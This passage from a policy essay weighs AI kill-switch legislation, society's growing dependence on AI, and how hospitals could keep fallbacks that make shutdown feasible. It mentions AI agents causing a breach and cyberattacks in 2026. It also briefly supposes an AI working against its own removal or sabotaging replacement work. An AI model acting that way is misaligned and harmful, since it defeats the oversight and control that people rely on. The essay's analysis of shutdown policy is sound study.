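| AI Kill Switch Act | Inference, particular accounts or a whole system | Secretary of Homeland Security, after an incident | Regulator must consider backups and damage to infrastructure | In a House committee on 26 November |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Advanced models sold in the United States | The company | Kennedy described only a switch | One senator blocked fast passage on 16 September |
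| California's recommendations | Models that pose an imminent catastrophic threat | State officials, if the company won't act | Least restrictive measure that removes the threat; order ends when the danger passes | Need legislation, which members could propose from 7 December |

California's recommendation is a change of position for Newsom. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). The incidents are a plausible reason for the change, but he is also a likely presidential candidate who wants to contrast himself with Trump. He also won't have to use the power himself, because California has elected Xavier Becerra to succeed him.

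The British government reportedly rejected calls from members of Parliament for a legal power to shut AI down in an emergency. According to TechRadar's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, the Cabinet Office told the BBC that it "cannot simply turn AI off", because blocking a model or closing infrastructure would not stop others from building and hosting the same model elsewhere. Kokotajlo agreed that a switch in one country "will do little to protect you" from superintelligent AI built in the United States.

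This argument concerns the benefit of a shutdown and would apply just as well if every British hospital had a perfect fallback, so the refusal is not evidence that the government thinks Britain depends on AI too heavily to switch it off. The argument is also weaker for some dangers than others. A British ban won't stop criminals abroad from using a model to attack Britain, but if a model is giving dangerous advice in British hospitals, switching it off in Britain solves most of Britain's problem.

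### How much of the opposition was about dependence

Some of the objections to the American bills also have little to do with dependence. Thierer argues that companies could end up meeting government standards and never exceeding them, and that officials are more likely to misuse a shutdown power than to stop a cyberattack with it. Paul wanted Congress to understand the technology first. He also asked, "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" He was objecting to the burden of installing a switch, which would exist even if every doctor could manage without the software.

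Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio came closer to arguing from dependence on AI, telling ITPro that a sudden shutdown could disrupt business operations overnight and do economic harm if officials used it too readily. But he recommended preparing for one by finding alternative models and not relying on a single supplier, and he expected clear rules to make businesses more willing to adopt AI. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security said smaller companies were more likely to depend on the same few models because large ones can afford a wider range.

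If Barlet is right about adoption, a kill switch law could make using the switch more disruptive, because businesses that trusted the government to stop a dangerous system might give AI more of their work. This wouldn't matter much if they also prepared fallbacks, as he advises, but those would take money and time, and businesses would feel reassured as soon as the law passed.

TechTarget reports that some companies, without waiting for legislation, have begun asking AI suppliers for contracts that let them intervene in the AI systems. These companies, at least, are planning for the possible loss of a service. However, a contract can also create confusion when the AI is built into other software. IT Brew notes that it may be unclear whether the supplier or the customer's head of IT has the authority to stop it.

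### How long the attention lasted

The political response slowed well before the incidents stopped. By mid-September, three AI bills were before the Senate or about to be: John Kennedy's kill switch bill, a safety bill from Josh Hawley, and a proposal by Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators expected none of them to advance. Fifty-seven days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the window for Congress to act before November's elections was "essentially shut".

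The elections gave the AI Kill Switch Act another chance. Democrats will control the House from January, and on 18 November House Democrats chose Lieu as caucus chair, their fourth most senior post. He wanted the bill passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January. On 26 November, 138 days after the attack on Hugging Face began, it was still in committee.

California moved faster, partly because it had less to create from scratch. In September, Newsom signed laws setting up a system of independent organisations to assess AI models and a register of AI auditors, and he then ordered officials to implement them sooner. The November recommendations would also require developers to demonstrate that they can shut a model down and to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. In the same week, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. If the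 lawsuit succeeds, it could make future incidents expensive for the company even if no model is shut down.

A bipartisan bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, may override some of California's measures. In its original form, it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, circulated a summary of a version that would preserve stricter state laws, but the bill's text had not yet changed.

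### What might happen after a larger shock

In 2026 the companies could stop the dangerous activity without interrupting the service they sold. They could probably do this again if a future incident also began with an unreleased model, even if the harm was much greater. They might pause training for six months instead of two weeks, while hospitals kept using the models they already had. The pauses of 2026 are reasonable evidence that companies would accept some delay, but a longer pause would be much harder to sustain if a rival refused to pause too.

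If the danger came from a widely used model, a company could restrict the model's capabilities or move customers to an earlier version. The Fable 5 suspension suggests that customers can tolerate this when the older model is nearly as good. Responding would be harder if every recent model shared a flaw, or if nobody could trace the danger to a particular model. Officials would then have to choose between leaving several companies' services running and shutting them all down at once, and they faced no similar choice in 2026.

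More serious harm would make officials more willing to shut AI down, but by the time it happened, people might depend on AI much more than they did in 2026. That year is a single case, with limited harm and partial reliance, so it can't show which of these changes would matter more. In ten years, a government that would now shut down a model after a hundred deaths might act only after a thousand, or it might be so much more frightened that it still acted after a hundred.

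The speed of the response is easier to extrapolate. Companies paused their own work within weeks, while Congress passed no shutdown law in the four months after the breach. A government that had to act within hours would have to use powers it already had, as the United States did in June when it used export controls to suspend Fable 5. If the AI Kill Switch Act were already in force, the Secretary could order the hospital's triage model shut off that afternoon. That order would be much easier to give if the hospital had trained enough nurses to do triage without the model, but the bill doesn't require anyone to train them.

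## The case that reliance will remain reversible

Training nurses to work without AI takes time, and some researchers expect there to be plenty of it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Princeton doctoral researcher Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. They think people can keep control of it without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so a "normal" technology can still be important.

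If a country comes to rely on AI one task at a time, it could notice that its hospitals were running short of triage nurses and train new ones years before the shortage made a shutdown infeasible.

### Slow adoption and many kinds of control

A better model can be released at any time, but a hospital that wants to use it has to rewrite procedures, retrain staff and satisfy regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They reviewed about 50 kinds of software that make predictions about individuals, such as whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most used simple, decades-old statistical methods. Hospitals have good reason to be careful. A sepsis-warning tool from the records company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. It had learned to treat a prescription for antibiotics as a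 sign of sepsis, so it could warn doctors about infections they were already treating.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to control AI mostly by methods between trusting it completely and approving every decision. Engineers already build circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a set limit, restrict what each program can access, and make actions reversible. The hospital's scheduling agent might halt after cancelling ten appointments in an hour, have no access to medical notes, and keep old bookings for a week so clerks could restore them. They expect supervising AI to become a growing part of human work, mainly because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be profitable. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that harm comes from deploying AI, not from developing it, which gives people many opportunities to intervene.

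The evidence on how quickly reliance is growing is mixed. Government surveys show most American firms still not using AI, but spending by heavy users has risen quickly. According to Big Technology, the number of customers paying Anthropic more than $100,000 a year rose from 1,500 in December 2025 to 11,900 in June 2026. Business spending on AI use stopped growing in August and September. An average can also hide early adopters such as programmers, and hospitals, banks and power companies need programmers to keep their software running.

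Electricity, which Narayanan and Kapoor use as a precedent, also shows that slow adoption can end in complete dependence. Factories took nearly 40 years to gain much from it because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines. After that, returning to steam would have meant rebuilding the factory. The slow pace gave societies time to make electricity safer, but Clarke argued that people would not now give it up. AI could therefore be a normal technology and still be infeasible to switch off across an economy. Narayanan and Kapoor make a much better case that people will be able to correct AI than that they will be able to do without it.

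They leave out military AI, where the pressure to keep up with rivals is probably strongest, and don't try to predict what will follow the first few decades of advanced AI.

### How they answered the events of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor's main policy is to improve society's resilience, or its capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), they prefer this to restricting what companies can release, because competitors can match the best models within months. They consider an intervention more extraordinary, and harder to justify, if it comes before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who didn't cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. An emergency order to shut down a model after a worrying test could do all three.

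But they admit that the American government has done little to build resilience. Building it takes legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, whereas the president can impose some restrictions alone. Slow adoption gives governments time to prepare, but they may not use it.

In September, after the Hugging Face breach, they published *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They conceded that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, had underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now say that controlling AI agents is an unsolved problem, though they are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace if companies and governments invest in it. They think methods OpenAI already knew about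 would have prevented the breach, and they want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do.

Narayanan and Kapoor haven't given up their broader argument. In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected AI's effects to take decades. He and Kapoor also think the incidents support what they call the continuity hypothesis, because the agents misbehaved openly while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, and because the public reacted strongly.

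That is a reasonable answer about misbehaving agents, but dependence gives no comparable warning. A hospital that can't work without AI will seem to run normally until the AI stops, unless someone has tested it without the AI. The concession about precautions also weakens the case for reversibility. OpenAI didn't isolate a test properly, even though doing so was in its own interest and would have cost far less than keeping standby staff. A hospital may be more careful than an AI company, but it won't necessarily pay for a fallback just because having one is prudent.

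### Whether institutions will still need people

Narayanan and Kapoor do not seem to have debated gradual disempowerment directly with Kulveit and colleagues. They come closest in a short passage on accumulative risk, Atoosa Kasirzadeh's idea that many AI-related harms could gradually weaken society. They consider such harms extremely serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. They share many of Kulveit and colleagues' worries, since they also expect AI to worsen inequality, concentrate power and help authoritarian governments.

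The main disagreement is over whether institutions will stop needing people. Kulveit and colleagues expect that they will. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that when machines take over a task, its price falls and people move to work that machines can't yet do, including specifying tasks for AI and supervising it. If so, governments would still need workers and taxpayers, and hospitals would still employ people who understand the work.

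theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, a blog post, argues that the whole dispute comes down to whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, including managing other AI. Developers could pay people to let them record any job that remained, then train the next model on the recordings. In that case the supervisors would go too, and a hospital would lose the last staff who might have taken over after a shutdown.

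Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* that developers could build AI to help workers instead of replacing them. But they acknowledge that economic incentives and the culture of computer science currently favour replacement. Keeping people in their jobs may therefore take deliberate effort.

Sienicki and Sienicki suggest that three things can keep delegating decisions to AI from disempowering people: real decision rights, options for replacing the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

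### Replacing a faulty model

If an update to the hospital's triage software is faulty, the supplier can restore the previous version. If the supplier can't or won't, the hospital can switch to another supplier.

Many businesses already pay more than one AI supplier. In September 2026, according to Ramp figures published by Big Technology, 55.9% of businesses paid for AI, 43.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. If these are all shares of the same group, at least 28.5% paid both companies, which is just over half of those that paid for any AI. Messer (2026), in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*, charts a rise from 68% to 81% in the share of enterprises running three or more model families. These firms have alternatives, but the figures don't establish whether they could move an important task from one model to another. For example, a hospital might use one company's model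 for triage and another's only to draft letters.

An alternative is also useless if the problem that stopped the original system stops it too. Suppose each of two suppliers is unavailable on 1% of days. If their failures are independent, both are down on one day in 10,000. If half of each supplier's failures come from outages at a cloud company they both use, both are down on about one day in 200, fifty times as often. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn about this kind of shared weakness. They cite the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s because so many organisations used it.

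Customers may not know what their suppliers have in common. In TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot describes a firm that moves its AI to a data centre in Frankfurt to keep it under European control. The application may still send requests to a model hosted elsewhere and rely on login services in several other countries. The executive thinks very few organisations know their own systems well enough to contain a problem quickly.

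Switching between AI suppliers may also become harder. In *Up the Stack* (2026), Narayanan and Kapur (Akash Kapur, not Sayash Kapoor) find that models are largely interchangeable today and that customers can change supplier cheaply. But competition should push prices down towards the cost of running the models, leaving little profit to recover trillions of dollars of investment. They expect AI companies to respond by selling complete products, embedding themselves in customers' operations and deliberately making it expensive to leave. Narayanan is a leading defender of the optimistic view, and these changes would weaken one of the best reasons for it.

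### Withdrawing in stages

A hospital that has to give up AI can start by shutting off a single agent. The ThoughtSpot executive recommends being able to revoke one agent's passwords and access without disturbing anything else. The hospital could then return scheduling to clerks, stop using AI for triage on weekdays, when senior nurses are available, and finally stop using it for triage at night. At each stage it could pause or go back if patients were suffering.

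This works unless the danger is urgent, and the earlier formula can show what "urgent" means. Let h be the harm from leaving the AI on for one more day, where 1 is the harm from a day with no scheduling, triage or records. If the hospital gives itself N days' notice, up to the T days that a replacement takes, the total harm is

(1 − f) × (T − N) + h × N.

Each extra day of notice adds h and saves 1 − f, so the hospital should use the full notice period if h is less than 1 − f and stop at once if h is greater.

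Suppose a hospital needs 180 days to replace a dangerous AI system, and each day the system runs does half as much harm as a day of full disruption. With no fallback, stopping at once causes 180 days of full disruption, while keeping the system running for those 180 days does harm equal to 90, so the hospital should leave it running while it prepares. If trained staff can prevent 80% of the disruption, stopping at once does harm equal to only 36 days of full disruption, so the hospital should do that. Preparation therefore reduces the harm of a shutdown and makes it sensible to act sooner.

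The formula treats the danger as steady and measurable. If the danger is a catastrophe that might happen on any day, officials will have to guess h, and a mistake could be irreversible. Staging also gives opponents a chance to cancel the plan at every step, and it assumes that the AI won't use the extra time to work against its own removal.

### Using AI to prepare for its removal

AI makes it tempting to let skills lapse, but it can also make itself quicker and cheaper to replace. The hospital could ask its AI to write ordinary scheduling software, which would keep running after the AI stopped. The AI could create hundreds of simulated patients for nurses to practise on. It could also help doctors turn five years of records into a one-page triage score based on pulse, breathing, temperature and age, which nurses could work out on paper. Narayanan and Kapoor's review found that much high-stakes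 prediction already relies on simple statistical methods, so a score like this need not be much worse than the software.

Some of this work is easy to check even if the hospital doesn't trust the AI. Doctors could apply the score to last year's patients and compare its rankings with their outcomes. A training manual is harder to check because its worst fault might be something it leaves out, such as a rare condition that looks harmless at first. A complete records system is harder still. Narayanan and Kapoor note that engineers have begun using formal verification to prove mathematically that AI-written code meets its specification. Such a proof doesn't help if the specification is wrong.

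A hostile AI could sabotage the work in ways that testing missed, but even help from an honest AI has limits. The hospital has to ask for it before the shutdown, when the manuals don't seem urgent. Somebody must also maintain the new software afterwards, and the hospital's programmers may be relying on AI themselves. Good manuals also can't make up for having too few nurses. AI might shorten the training of new nurses, but the hospital would still have to find people to train.

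### Who pays for the fallback

Narayanan and Kapoor think markets often reward safety. Their example is self-driving cars, where Waymo had a strong safety culture and became the market leader. Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025, while Uber was notoriously careless about safety and had to sell its self-driving unit. Three companies are too few to prove that safety caused success, but customers and regulators plausibly punish a company whose cars hit people.

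Social media's harms are difficult to trace to a particular product, so companies had less reason to prevent them and regulators were slow to act. A hospital's failure during an AI outage would be much easier to trace, which should encourage the hospital to prepare. However, it has to pay for a fallback every year, even though outages are rare.

Suppose a fallback costs the hospital 2 million a year, and each year there is a 5% chance that its supplier closes. Without a fallback, the closure would cost the hospital 20 million in lost fees and compensation, and cost patients and neighbouring hospitals another 40 million. If the fallback prevents all of this, it is worth 1 million a year to the hospital and 3 million to everyone together. The hospital won't buy it, although society would be better off if it did. A grant or insurance discount of more than 1 million a year would change its decision,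 as would a law requiring every hospital to have a fallback. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety races between companies end once regulation makes them bear the costs of their carelessness.

They also see little reason for countries to compete by lowering safety standards, because accidents mostly harm the country that allows them. Countries had an arms race in nuclear weapons but none in nuclear power. This is a fair argument about hospitals, since a country that loses its triage nurses mostly endangers its own patients. It is weaker for exporters, who could lose sales to foreign competitors that don't pay for standby staff, and it doesn't apply to armies.

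Firms also prepare mainly for events they have experienced. Most have lost a service for a few hours, so they can justify a second supplier to their shareholders. No firm has been through a halt of all AI, and spending heavily to prepare for one would probably be a commercial waste, even if the country needed firms to do it.

### Six months or one day

The hospital could use all four mechanisms to change suppliers over six months. It would sign the new contract before the old one ends, and keep the option of returning to the old supplier for as long as possible.

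| Month | What the hospital does | How it could turn back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists every connection to the old system and copies the records | Nothing has changed yet |
| 2 | Runs the new triage software on real cases but hides its rankings from nurses | Switch the new software off |
| 3 | Moves scheduling | Restore the old bookings |
| 4 | Moves triage on weekdays | Use the old software, which still runs at night |
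| 5 | Moves all triage, then records | Use the old system, which receives new entries every evening |
| 6 | Keeps the old system on standby, then ends the contract | Possible until the last day |

The old supplier's AI could help convert the records, and the new supplier's AI could check the result. A regulator might require the hospital to rehearse the move. Something will still go wrong, but the hospital would probably lose at most a few days of normal service and pay two suppliers for half a year.

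If the hospital lost every AI supplier on the same day, it would have to replace software with people. Suppose this takes two years. With no fallback, the formula gives the equivalent of 730 days of full disruption. Trained staff who could prevent 80% of the harm would reduce this to 146 days. The hospital couldn't switch to its second supplier, whose AI would have stopped too, and it couldn't easily borrow nurses, since every other hospital would need its own.

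The formula gives zero disruption with two years' notice, but only if the whole country could train enough people in that time. If nursing schools could train only a quarter of the extra nurses needed each year, the transition would take four years. To keep an economy-wide shutdown feasible, a government would therefore need to pay for extra training places before it had any reason to order a shutdown.

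### Which shutdowns each mechanism protects

| Mechanism | One agent | One model | One company's services | AI across an economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Yes, by another agent or a clerk | Yes, unless the alternatives share the fault | Yes, by a rival on separate infrastructure | No |
| Staged withdrawal | Seldom necessary | Yes, if the danger can wait | Yes, if the company can keep running meanwhile | Yes, with years of notice |
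| AI-assisted preparation | Seldom necessary | Helps with testing the alternative | Helps with moving records and connections | Could help greatly, if finished beforehand |
| Incentives to keep fallbacks | Strong | Fairly strong | Moderate, and stronger with regulation | Weak unless governments pay or require it |

The case for reversibility is strong for one agent or one model, and fairly good for one company, provided that customers can still leave and their suppliers don't have too much in common. For AI across an economy, it depends on governments starting to prepare years ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of the American government's efforts gives little reason to expect that.

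Measures that make small shutdowns easier can also make an economy-wide one harder. Narayanan and Kapoor favour competition and open models, which anyone can download and run, and they acknowledge that this approach could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. A hospital running an open model on its own computers could keep using it if an AI company closed, but a government trying to halt all AI would find that model harder to shut down.
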